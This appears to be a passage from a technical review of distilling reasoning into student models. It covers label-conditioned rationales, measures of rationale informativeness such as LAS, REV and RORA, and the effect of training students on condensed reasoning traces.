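In the misinformation study, Wang and colleagues started with rationales that passed a label check and tested whether stricter selection adds anything. They scored each rationale by how much its steps contributed to the verdict, and by whether it used lines of argument that were influential across several rationales for the same claim. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter student on the 200,000 best examples. The table compares its average accuracy over four test sets with that of students trained on other data.

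| Training data | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no rationales | 316,000 | 58.3% |
| Correct rationales from gpt-oss-120b | 180,000 | 66.2% |
| Correct rationales from all three Qwen models | 598,000 | 75.8% |
| Correct rationales from Qwen3-32B | 202,000 | 78.8% |
| Rationales chosen by the stricter selection | 200,000 | 83.1% |

The stricter selection beat the full set of correct rationales by 7.3 points with a third of the data. Part of that gain may come from leaving out weaker teachers, because Qwen3-32B's correct rationales alone beat the full set by 3 points. The stricter selection beat Qwen3-32B's correct rationales by 4.3 points.

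Rationales from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from Qwen3-32B passed the same label check in similar numbers, but the students trained on them differ by 12.6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call over-verification, in which the OpenAI model runs many checks on each claim and tends to answer "fake" if any of them fails. In nearly half of its rationales, almost every step had a negative Δ.

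The pass rate gives a rough idea of how many rationales could have passed by luck. The three Qwen models wrote about 948,000 rationales, and 598,000 of them (63%) had the right verdict. If sound rationales always passed and flawed ones passed half the time, 26% of all the rationales would be sound, and nearly 60% of those that passed would be flawed. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because a model can reason well and still reach the wrong verdict for lack of a fact. But a 63% pass rate on a two-way question is weak evidence of good reasoning.

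Some fields have hardly any labels to check against. In *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied how switching off a gene or adding a drug affects the activity of other genes in a cell. The possible answers are up, down and unchanged, and each label requires a laboratory experiment. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 48,000 traces and scored its uncertainty about each one using both the agreement among repeated attempts and the probability the model assigned to its own text. They kept the least uncertain 10% for each predicted answer. Ranking all the traces together worked badly because typical uncertainty differed between answers.

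A student trained on this tenth reached 0.57 accuracy, compared with 0.48 for a random tenth and 0.52 for all 48,000 traces. Training with real labels gave 0.62, but in that case the teacher also saw the labels before writing, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of checking against them.

The uncertainty filter raised the share of correct answers only from 42% to 45%, so most of the examples it kept were wrong. The student's gain of 9 points over the random tenth therefore probably has other causes as well. Better reasoning may be one of them. Stoisser and colleagues showed a few traces to experts, who found sound biology in the low-uncertainty examples and serious errors in the others. But the filter will keep a mistake that the teacher makes every time, because the teacher will look certain.

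### When the teacher has seen the label

Label-conditioned rationales often contain phrases such as "this supports the given label". Developers remove these phrases or discard the traces that contain them, as NVIDIA did with its search patterns. This is reasonable, because a student won't receive a label in use and shouldn't learn to refer to one. But deleting the phrase changes only the wording. "Applying the tariff gives £250, which supports the given label" becomes version B, which still contains no reasons. The deletion also removes the clearest sign that the teacher was given the answer. Unless the dataset records that fact separately, a later reader can't easily tell whether the teacher derived the answer or justified one it already had.

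Whether seeing the label improves a model's reasoning seems to depend on the task. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four models with and without the correct answer. On one benchmark the models looked for faulty steps in existing solutions, and on another they wrote reasoning that automatic metrics scored. The answer did not help consistently. With it, GPT-5.4-nano's F1 score for finding logically invalid steps fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning on school mathematics problems got slightly worse. The exception was explaining how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second, where all four models improved a little.

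Shi and colleagues found that including the label in the prompt had a clearer benefit on language-understanding tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, where two annotators rated the resulting rationales considerably higher. The rating scheme favours this result because it defines a faithful rationale as one that accurately reflects the input text *and the final label*. A rationale that supports another answer therefore gets a lower rating even if it matches the teacher's reasoning exactly. High ratings also didn't guarantee useful training data. A student model with half a billion parameters averaged 73.4 after training on labels alone, but 61.3 when it learned to write a rationale before its answer.

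Both studies found a benefit on tasks where the label describes something the model can see in the text. If a model knows that two questions mean the same thing, it knows what to look for. A parcel's price is less helpful because a teacher that knows the answer is £250 still can't tell from it whether the reason is a cap or a lower rate. A wrong guess produces a rationale like version C.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It studies whether an image is persuasive for a given message, such as "Make coffee at home". The teachers saw the image, the message and the label, and wrote rationales from several perspectives. The similarity in meaning between these and independently written rationales, measured automatically, was 91.6%.

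This suggests that the label didn't change the content much, but the measure is crude. Two texts about the same coffee machine in the same kitchen will have a lot in common even if one calls the image persuasive and the other doesn't, because a single word can decide the verdict.

Lee and colleagues also checked samples of the training rationales for consistency with their labels and for grounding, meaning that the image supported what they said. Between 98.1% and 100% were consistent, depending on the teacher, but only 79.9% to 85.6% were grounded. A label-consistency filter would therefore have kept almost all of them, including most of the 14% to 20% that the judge considered ungrounded. The true ungrounded share may be lower, because the judge was stricter than people. In a separate comparison, 78.6% of its disagreements with human raters were over rationales that it rejected and they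 accepted.

Students trained on these rationales classified images about as accurately as students trained on labels alone, and their own rationales were grounded 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for untrained models that wrote a rationale before answering. So training on label-conditioned rationales can make a student's own rationales more grounded, even though some of the training rationales describe things that aren't there.

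### The legal study

How a developer asks for a label-conditioned rationale also matters. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict judgments in Chinese criminal cases. The teacher received the facts of a case and the court's judgment, and had to explain how the facts led to the judgment. In early experiments it tended to start from the judgment and argue backwards. Kang and colleagues therefore required four steps in order: extract the facts, find the relevant statute, determine the charge, and work out the sentence. Students learned to imitate these explanations, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions, completion of the four steps, and consistency between them.

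Kang and colleagues tested the fixed order by regenerating the rationales with an unconstrained prompt that put the answer first, then retraining the student. They scored the student's predicted sentences on a scale where 1 is an exact match with the court's sentence and larger relative errors score lower. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 0.551 with the four-step rationales and 0.522 with the answer-first ones.

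The gap was much larger on a test of whether predictions change with the facts. Legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The student trained on four-step rationales shifted its prediction in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases, and the other student did so in 60%.

This is good evidence that backward explanations make worse training data. It doesn't show what would happen if the developers hid the judgment, because the teacher saw it under both prompts. Reinforcement learning also accounts for some of the 83%. Before that stage, the student trained on four-step rationales reached 61%, and the paper gives no corresponding figure for the answer-first student. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher's rationales may be justifications written after the fact.

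A check on the statute and the charge would accept the reasoning in one of the paper's outputs, even though it relies on details missing from the printed facts of the case. A man pushed his neighbour during an argument about drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke a leg. The model names the right statute and charge. It estimates a sentence of about one year, then reduces this to ten months, citing a voluntary surrender and a confession. The printed facts mention neither, and the court's sentence was 12 months.

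### When is it worth showing the label?

The main argument for showing the teacher the labels is that the training data then covers more questions. If a teacher solves 1% of the questions in some category, a developer who hides the labels needs about 100 attempts for each correct trace, and the student's training data may include almost nothing from that category. A teacher that is shown the label produces a rationale for every question on the first attempt. Some of these rationales may be sound, because recognising why an answer is right can be easier than finding it.

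The argument against showing the teacher the label is that the check stops working. In the simple model above, hiding the label and filtering gives a sound share of s / (s + (1 − s)c). Showing the label gives a better dataset only if it raises the sound share of the teacher's traces above that figure. If 60% of the traces are sound without the label, showing it would have to raise that share to 86% on four-option questions, or to 75% on two-option questions. Ling and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects, so such a large improvement looks unlikely for most reasoning tasks.

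If only 10% of the traces for hard multiple-choice questions are sound, filtering with the label hidden still leaves a dataset that is 69% flawed, because most of the matches are lucky guesses. To do as well, the hint needs to raise the sound share only from 10% to 31%. On hard open-ended questions, the filter works well and the hint would have to raise the share to about 92%, but hiding the label leaves very few examples to train on.

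As a compromise, STaR shows the model the answer only after it has failed, which preserves the check on the first attempt. In the four-option example, 700 of 1,000 traces pass the first time, and 100 of those are flawed. The model then retries the other 300 with the answer shown. If the hint leads to sound reasoning in half of these cases, 25% of the final dataset is flawed. If it never does, 40% is flawed, the same as if the developer had shown every label from the start. In both cases most of the flawed traces come from the second attempt, so a developer has good reason to mark all second-attempt traces and to test a student trained without them.

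## How can one measure whether a condensed rationale carries the answer?

A second-reader check doesn't show whether the second model needed the rationale. Comparing that model's performance with and without the rationale is more informative. Researchers have refined this comparison several times, mostly to avoid giving high scores to texts that just state the answer. All the resulting measures test whether a rationale is enough to reach the answer, so a rationale can score well and still misrepresent the trace.

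### Counting right answers

A reader is any model that predicts an answer from the text it receives. Let s(x, r′) be 1 if the reader gives the label y after seeing the question x and the condensed rationale r′, and 0 if it doesn't. Let s(x) be the same score when it sees only the question. The gain for one example is

d = s(x, r′) − s(x).

The value d is 1 if the rationale corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 if it makes no difference. The average of d over a dataset is the gain in accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues used this average as a metric called RQ, for rationale quality.

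The obvious weakness of this measure is that a rationale consisting only of the answer gets full marks. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a partial remedy in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, usually shortened to LAS. A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs, so their reader predicts ŷ, the answer given by the model that wrote the explanation, rather than the label y. In data that has passed a teacher-answer check, ŷ = y, so the two targets are the same.

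LAS first sorts the explanations. The reader sees each explanation without the question, and if it can still predict ŷ, the explanation counts as leaking. The score then gives both groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average d for leaking explanations + average d for the others).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 60% to 55%. The average gain over all 1,000 is 24.7 percentage points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (28 − 5)/2 = 11.5.

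The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Hase and colleagues tested a model that answered commonsense multiple-choice questions and then explained its answers. Readers predicted the model's answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% when people had written the explanations. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3, and the human ones scored 14.7.

"Leaking" is broader here than label leakage, since a sound explanation that ends with its conclusion also leaks. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on a task about whether one sentence implies another, but they don't consider leaking a fault in itself.

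LAS stops leaking explanations from dominating the average, but it doesn't penalize a leak. A bare answer that corrects the reader still has d = 1 within its group. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. This would be a common problem with condensed rationales, because most of them end with the answer.

Human ratings don't obviously help. When Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

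### Counting bits

Accuracy also ignores how confident the reader is. Suppose a reader gives the right option in a four-option question a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. A rationale then raises the right option to 0.9. The reader's first choice was already right, so d = 0, although the rationale clearly helped. In bits, where one bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability, the rationale adds

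log₂(0.9 / 0.4) = 1.17 bits.

A rationale that lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 would score −1.17.

Standard information theory averages such quantities for an ideal reader. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the mutual information between two variables as the reduction in uncertainty about one from knowing the other: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H is the uncertainty (entropy).

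The ideal reader can extract anything the text determines, however much computation that takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to show why this is a problem. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans because an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to any real eavesdropper.

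Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of permitted readers, V. A reader f in V takes some text x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any permitted reader can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

(The formal definition uses an infimum, in case no single reader attains the minimum.) V-information is the amount by which the text reduces this uncertainty:

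I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. The definition also requires that a reader be able to ignore the text it is given, so V-information is never negative on average, although a single misleading text can have a negative score.

To evaluate a rationale, one wants the information it adds to the question. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to cover this in 2021:

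I_V(R′ → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R′).

In practice, a developer trains two reader models of the same type, one on questions alone and one on questions with rationales, and averages the difference in the log-probability they assign to the label across examples. The 1.17 bits above is this difference for one example. This measure is finer than accuracy, but like accuracy, it gives a high score to a rationale that only states the answer.

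### Discounting the bare answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, change what the rationale has to improve on. For each example they build a vacuous sentence b that joins the question and the label without giving a reason. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One reader, g′, sees only b, and another, g, sees b and the rationale. The score is

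REV = log g[r′, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

A rationale that repeats b should score about zero, one that adds a relevant reason should score above zero, and one that points to another answer should score below zero.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, vacuous sentences scored low on REV, as intended, but high on LAS and RQ. Chen and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge four types of rationale on 230 examples. REV ranked the types in the same order as the workers did, but LAS and RQ did not. On the sentence-implication task, even human rationales averaged only 0.08 on REV, compared with 0.79 on ECQA, because most followed a template such as "A implies B".

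REV doesn't test whether the information a rationale adds is true. Chen and colleagues scored rationales that two large models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% compared with 77%), but its rationales had a slightly higher average REV score (0.99 compared with 0.92). Both models supplied new information in support of their answers, including the wrong ones.

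There is also a problem with the baseline. Since b contains the label, a good reader may become nearly certain of the label from b alone, which leaves the rationale nothing to add. If b raises the label's probability to 0.97, even a perfect rationale can add at most log₂(1/0.97) = 0.04 bits. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out this weakness and go back to the question as the baseline. To deal with leaks, they train the reader to ignore them:

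1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. A model this simple can't follow the reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the correct label stays attached to the example. For a yes-or-no question, one version might end "the answer is True" and another "the answer is False".
3. The reader trains on all the versions together, with a penalty if its predictions work better on some versions than on others. The rewritten words no longer indicate the label, so the reader has to rely on the rest.

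The RORA score is the log-probability this reader gives to the label, minus that of a reader which sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, that each require several facts to answer. The human-written rationales list the relevant facts. The measures use different scales, so only scores within the same column can be compared.

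| Rationale | Information gain without leak removal | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives similar scores to the first two rows and lower scores to the others, as a good measure should. Without leak removal, the bare answer scores 0.673, close to the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 that a reader with no idea about a yes-or-no question would gain from being told the answer. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, presumably because the vacuous sentence only implies "True" or "False" and the bare answer removes the remaining doubt.

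RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human judges. But Jiang and colleagues designed both the measure and the test, and REV had also done well on tests its own designers chose.

### The three parcel rationales

Suppose a reader tends not to apply the price cap, so from the question alone it gives £300 a probability of 0.6 and £250 a probability of 0.4. The table shows how the three versions of the parcel rationale might score, based on invented probabilities. The reader gives £250 a probability of 0.9 after version A or C, 0.98 after version B, and 0.97 after the vacuous sentence "A 20 kg parcel costs £250". Adding A or C to that sentence would raise the probability to 0.99. For RORA, the probabilities are 0.85 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C.

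| Measure | A: "20 × 15 = 300, above the maximum, so £250." | B: "Applying the tariff gives £250." | C: "20 × £12.50 = £250." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain (d) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LAS | d = 1, leaking | d = 1, leaking | d = 1, leaking |
| Usable information beyond the question | 1.17 bits | 1.29 bits | 1.17 bits |
| REV | 0.03 bits | 0 bits | 0.03 bits |
| RORA | 1.09 bits | 0 bits | 1.00 bits |

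Accuracy can't distinguish the three versions, and neither can LAS, which would be undefined for a dataset of such rationales. The plain information score ranks B, the version without reasons, highest because it states the price most directly. REV ranks B last, but by a small margin that could easily disappear in practice. RORA clearly separates B from the other two, because without "£250" B contains nothing useful, while A still mentions the maximum and C still contains a multiplication.

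No measure in the table reliably separates A from C. C would score clearly lower only with a reader that noticed the wrong rate.

### When the question already fixes the answer

The tariff and the weight determine the parcel's price, so an ideal reader has no uncertainty left once it has seen the question. In symbols, H(Y | X) = 0. A rationale can't reduce uncertainty that isn't there, so

I(Y; R′ | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R′) = 0 − 0 = 0.

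A mathematics problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, so every rationale for it, from a complete proof to a blank page, adds zero information in the ordinary conditional sense. Ordinary conditional information therefore can't be used to compare rationales. A rationale for such a problem is valuable only because real readers can't always work out the answer from the problem alone, so the measure has to refer to a particular class of reader.

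In other tasks the question doesn't settle the label. Suppose human annotators mark a certain type of borderline message as harmful half the time, and the teacher's trace about one such message reaches no conclusion. Here a general limit applies. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* states that no processing, deterministic or random, can increase the mutual information between two variables. If a compressor sees only the question and the trace, then

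I(Y; R′) ≤ I(Y; X, R).

If a compressor sees only the question and the trace, its summary can't give even an ideal reader more information about the annotators' verdict than those two sources do together. This limit doesn't hold if the compressor also sees the label, because it can then write "This message is harmful", which adds one bit of information that was in neither source. Griot and colleagues gave their compressors the question, the trace and the answer.

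The limit doesn't apply to usable information. Decrypting a message adds no ordinary information but makes the message far more useful to a person, and Xu and colleagues show that V-information can rise in this way. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to models that monitor other models' reasoning. Writing out the reasoning can make cues that were implicit in an output usable by a limited monitor.

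A condensed rationale may legitimately help a reader more than the full trace does, because the compressor cut a long detour that confused the reader, for example. The score could also rise because the compressor copied the label. Developers can't distinguish these cases by the score alone, so they should record whether the compressor saw the label.

### From measures to training objectives

A measure of how much a text helps a reader can also serve as a reward for a model that writes such texts. In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried a reward that rose with the probability a reader gave to the model's answer after seeing the question and the explanation, and fell with the probability it gave after seeing the explanation alone. In one setting, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. LAS improved slightly, but only one of the four changes they measured with this training method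 was statistically significant. The penalty is also rather crude, because it lowers the reward for version A if it states its conclusion.

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, use a reader's confidence to train a compressor. The compressor receives a question and a trace, but not the label, and writes several shorter versions. A frozen reasoning model then scores each version r′:

- answer confidence is log P(y | x, r′), the log-probability of the correct answer given the question and the condensed trace, divided by the number of tokens in the answer;
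- thinking confidence is log P(r′ | x), the log-probability of the condensed trace itself, divided by its number of tokens.

The reward is answer confidence plus β times thinking confidence, with β = 1.2 in the main experiments. It has no separate term for brevity because the compressor is already instructed to write a concise version.

Unlike the information gain, ConMax's answer confidence doesn't subtract log P(y | x), the frozen model's confidence without any rationale. Training compares condensed traces written for the same question, so subtracting this shared baseline would change nothing. ConMax therefore in effect rewards the information that the condensed trace gives the frozen model beyond the question.

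It therefore has the same weakness as the plain information score. Hu and colleagues describe no step that hides the answer, so a condensed version that states the answer clearly will get high answer confidence even if it gives no reasons. Thinking confidence, which they describe as a check on coherence and validity, is a log-probability. It measures how likely the frozen model would be to write the text, so a familiar sentence with a false premise can score well.

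Even so, the compressor doesn't seem to have written bare answers. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 54.2% on five mathematics and science benchmarks after training on the original traces. After training on ConMax's versions, they averaged 53.5%, with outputs 43% shorter. When Hu and colleagues only prompted a model to condense the traces, the average fell to 38.1%. With β = 0, so that only the answer counted, students scored 51.4% and still wrote about 4,300 tokens per problem, which they could hardly have learned to do from data without reasoning. The compressor's detailed instructions to keep corrections and alternative approaches may have prevented a collapse into bare answers.

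Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, train a model to shorten its own reasoning, with no separate teacher. They start from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding the smallest representation of an input that still predicts a target. In its standard form, a trace earns credit for any information about the answer, including information that the question already supplies. Their conditional version gives credit only for what the trace Z adds to the question, and charges for what it carries over from the question:

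maximise I(Z; Y | X) − β I(X; Z).

But Massoli and colleagues also assume that every question has a unique answer. The first term is then zero for every possible trace, for the reason given above. The theory suggests the objective, but the signal that actually trains the model comes from two substitutes for these terms. An automatic verifier gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A frozen language model that never sees the question then charges for each token according to how surprising it is:

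reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + β Σ log Q(zₜ | earlier tokens).

The logarithms are negative, so the sum acts as a penalty. With the milder setting, β = 0.00005, the penalty for a trace with a total surprisal of 5,000 is 0.25. If Q gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, each token in the trace would add the same amount, and the formula would reduce to an ordinary length penalty.

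Penalizing tokens by surprisal seems to work better than penalizing length. With the milder setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR improved from 44.8% to 46.3% on five mathematics benchmarks while its reasoning shrank by 24%. Massoli and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed penalty per token. At about the same average output length, the models trained with surprisal-based penalties were 1.6 to 3.9 points more accurate.

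Neither part of this reward measures whether the trace contains reasons. If the model can apply the price cap without writing it down, "Applying the tariff gives £250" earns the same 1 as version A and probably uses fewer tokens. Such a trace is fine for a model that only needs to answer briefly, but it would be poor training text for a student that can't yet apply the cap. A developer who wants to teach with such traces should therefore test them with a weaker reader.

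### Which reader, and what should it see?

All these scores depend on the reader, and a strong reader may predict the answer without the rationale. If the reader already gives the label a probability of 0.97, an excellent rationale will score at most about 0.04 bits higher than an empty one. A low score then shows only that the question was easy for that reader.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave one model's reasoning to other models after using a separate model to remove explicit statements of the answer. On 100 medical calculation problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 10% right without any reasoning and 34% with reasoning from QwQ-32B, a much larger model. GPT-OSS-20B, which is stronger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, got 45% right without the reasoning and 39% with it. With only 100 problems, that six-point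 drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the stronger model benefited. The same reasoning can therefore appear very useful or useless depending on which model is tested with it.

A weaker reader leaves more room for improvement, but it can be too weak. A model that can't multiply 20 by 15 gains little from version A, however good the rationale is. The most relevant reader is probably a copy of the student before training, since the text has to help that model. Scores for the same texts also depend on the reader. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one reader model, T5, with another, DeBERTa, the RORA score of the human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381, although the facts scored well above the vacuous sentences with both readers. It is therefore safer to rank rationales using one reader than to set a fixed pass mark.

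A bad rationale can also mislead a strong reader. In the medical experiment, shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 45% to 24%.

Another option is to hide the answer, as Pal and colleagues did, so that the reader must work it out. A judge that sees the correct answer, like the one Griot and colleagues used to check their compressed traces, can't provide this kind of evidence. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related test of whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial trace.

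Masking makes version B useless, as it should. But masking is hard to do thoroughly when the label is a verdict. If a rationale for "harmful" describes a message as a threat, the description both gives away the label and justifies it. Jiang and colleagues note that leaked and legitimate content are usually too entangled to separate completely, so they train the reader to ignore leaks rather than simply deleting the words.

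The result also depends on whether the reader sees the question. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), readers see a mathematics trace without the problem, cut off before its answer, and have to predict where it is heading. This is a reasonable test of a full trace, which usually restates the facts it needs, but a condensed rationale often omits facts given in the question. Version A, which is sound, would become "20 × 15 = 300, above the maximum, so" and fail, because a reader without the question can't know that the maximum is £250. Version C, which uses an invented rate, would become "20 × £12.50 =" and pass, because anyone can complete the multiplication.

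## What do students lose when they are trained on condensed reasoning?

The measures in the previous section score a rationale by what it gives a reader, but developers more often judge condensed data by training one student model on full traces and another on condensed ones, then comparing their scores on a benchmark. The student trained on condensed traces usually scores somewhat lower. The gap depends on the subject, the method of condensing and the benchmark, and a small gap doesn't mean that the rationales are intact.

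### Full traces against rewritten ones

Griot and colleagues made this comparison using correct traces from two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. Two compressors, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, each rewrote every trace using the same generic instruction to keep the essential steps, key insights and final answer. Llama cut the Qwen teacher's traces to 14.2% of their original length on average, and Ministral cut them to 8.6%. The gpt-oss teacher's traces were terser to begin with, and the compressors cut them to 21.0% and 14.7%, respectively.

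The 48 main runs trained four student models on the results. Most of the students were trained both by full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources. The table shows overall accuracy after full fine-tuning.

| Teacher | Student | Raw traces | Llama's versions | Ministral's versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
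| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.532 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.715 | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.866 | 0.834 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.754 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.577 | 0.519 | 0.516 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 | 0.669 | 0.671 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.844 | 0.776 | 0.767 |

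Students trained on raw traces scored higher than those trained on condensed traces in every row, and in every LoRA run. Condensing lowered scores by 2.2 to 8.5 points. One low score has a separate cause. The smallest student, trained on Llama's versions of the Qwen traces, failed to stop writing on 23% of the questions. A better compressor might also reduce the loss, since the trained compressor in ConMax lowered its students' scores by less than a point on average.

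Training on condensed traces still worked much better than training on answers alone. With no reasoning in its training data, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 0.781 with LoRA and only 0.550 with full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned student wrote until it hit the length limit on almost every question.

### What the average hides

Condensed traces also contain fewer training tokens, which could explain some of the loss or hide some of the benefit of rewriting. To control for this, Griot and colleagues cut off each of the Qwen teacher's raw traces at the length of Ministral's version and attached the correct answer, which the shortened reasoning had usually not reached. They then trained the student on the result.

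The Llama student scored much lower when trained on the fragments than when trained on rewrites (0.596 against 0.652 with full fine-tuning, and 0.417 against 0.621 with LoRA). For the two largest students, however, the fragments gave higher overall scores than Ministral's rewrites. The scores by subject look very different.

| Student and training text | Mathematics | Medicine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
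| Qwen3.5-9B, raw traces | 0.954 | 0.770 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Ministral's versions | 0.895 | 0.711 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, cut-off traces | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.830 |
| gpt-oss-20B, raw traces | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss-20B, Ministral's versions | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.754 |
| gpt-oss-20B, cut-off traces | 0.453 | 0.671 | 0.769 |

In mathematics, the students trained on fragments scored 28 and 43 points lower than those trained on rewrites. But they scored slightly higher in medicine, and mathematics was a small part of the test, so their overall average was higher. This happened even though the fragments lacked most of the reasoning and the rewrites summarised all of it. A large model can probably already answer many medical questions from recall, without writing out an argument, but it can't do a long calculation that way.

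Training loss also made the fragments look better than they were. It was lower on the fragments than on Ministral's versions in every configuration, but students trained on the fragments were usually weaker.

Griot and colleagues say that condensing hurts students' performance most in medicine. With the Qwen teacher and full fine-tuning, the three larger students lost 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine, compared with 1.4 to 4.0 in science. They attribute this to medical traces being dense with drug names, dosages and contraindications, so that deleting a word loses more information than it would in a wordy derivation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the pattern is weaker with the other teacher, gpt-oss. Two of the three larger students trained on gpt-oss traces lost more in mathematics than in medicine, and the Llama student lost 10 to 14 points in mathematics.

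That same Llama student is the one exception to the rule that raw traces win. When it learned from the Qwen teacher, it scored higher in mathematics with condensed traces, at 0.702 and 0.681 compared with 0.671 for raw traces. The gap was wider with LoRA, at 0.581 and 0.546 against 0.458. Trained on raw traces, the student learned to write at length like the teacher and reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer on 6% of all questions with full fine-tuning and 15% with LoRA, compared with at most 1% when it trained on condensed traces. With the terser gpt-oss teacher, raw traces won in mathematics again, by 0.812 to 0.709 and 0.671. The exception therefore reflects the length limit and doesn't show that the condensed traces explained the mathematics better.

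### Did the compressors damage the traces?

Griot and colleagues checked correctness before condensing and then attached the verified answer unchanged. A compressor could therefore drop a case or invent a constant without changing the recorded answer. Their conclusion leaves verifying that the answer survives condensing to future work, but an appendix reports an audit in which gpt-oss-120B compared the condensed versions with the Qwen teacher's originals. It rated about 98% of them faithful and judged that about 97% would support the correct answer if read alone.

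On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the second figure fell to about 85%, even though the judge rated more than 99% of the same texts faithful. This is odd because a faithful summary of a correct solution should support its answer. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The compressors may have stopped before the final number, or the judge may have been inconsistent.

Griot and colleagues infer that corrupted reasoning explains little of the loss in accuracy, because only 2% of the condensed versions were unfaithful. They attribute most of the loss to the removal of redundant deliberation that the student would otherwise have imitated. Consistent with this account, the 9-billion-parameter student wrote a median of 4,180 characters of reasoning after training on raw traces and 685 after training on Ministral's versions, which left it much less room to work things out. But the judge's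 instructions allowed compressors to omit redundant exploration, so the audit can't establish whether exploration that looked redundant to the judge was also redundant for a student.

### Deleting numbers, words and steps

Lyu and colleagues varied the method of condensing while keeping the students and tests the same. In their deletion experiments, they used three scores to decide what to remove. Two, entropy and surprisal, are based on how predictable the text is to a language model. The third comes from LLMLingua-2, a model trained to estimate whether a token is worth keeping. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained on short traces, with a target of keeping 70% of each trace. The general tests are multiple-choice exams in science and other academic subjects.

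| Training text | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 75.3 | 40.1 |
| Whole steps deleted by entropy | 74.8 | 40.8 |
| Tokens deleted by LLMLingua-2 | 74.1 | 39.6 |
| Tokens deleted by entropy | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| Tokens deleted by surprisal | 15.8 | 33.5 |

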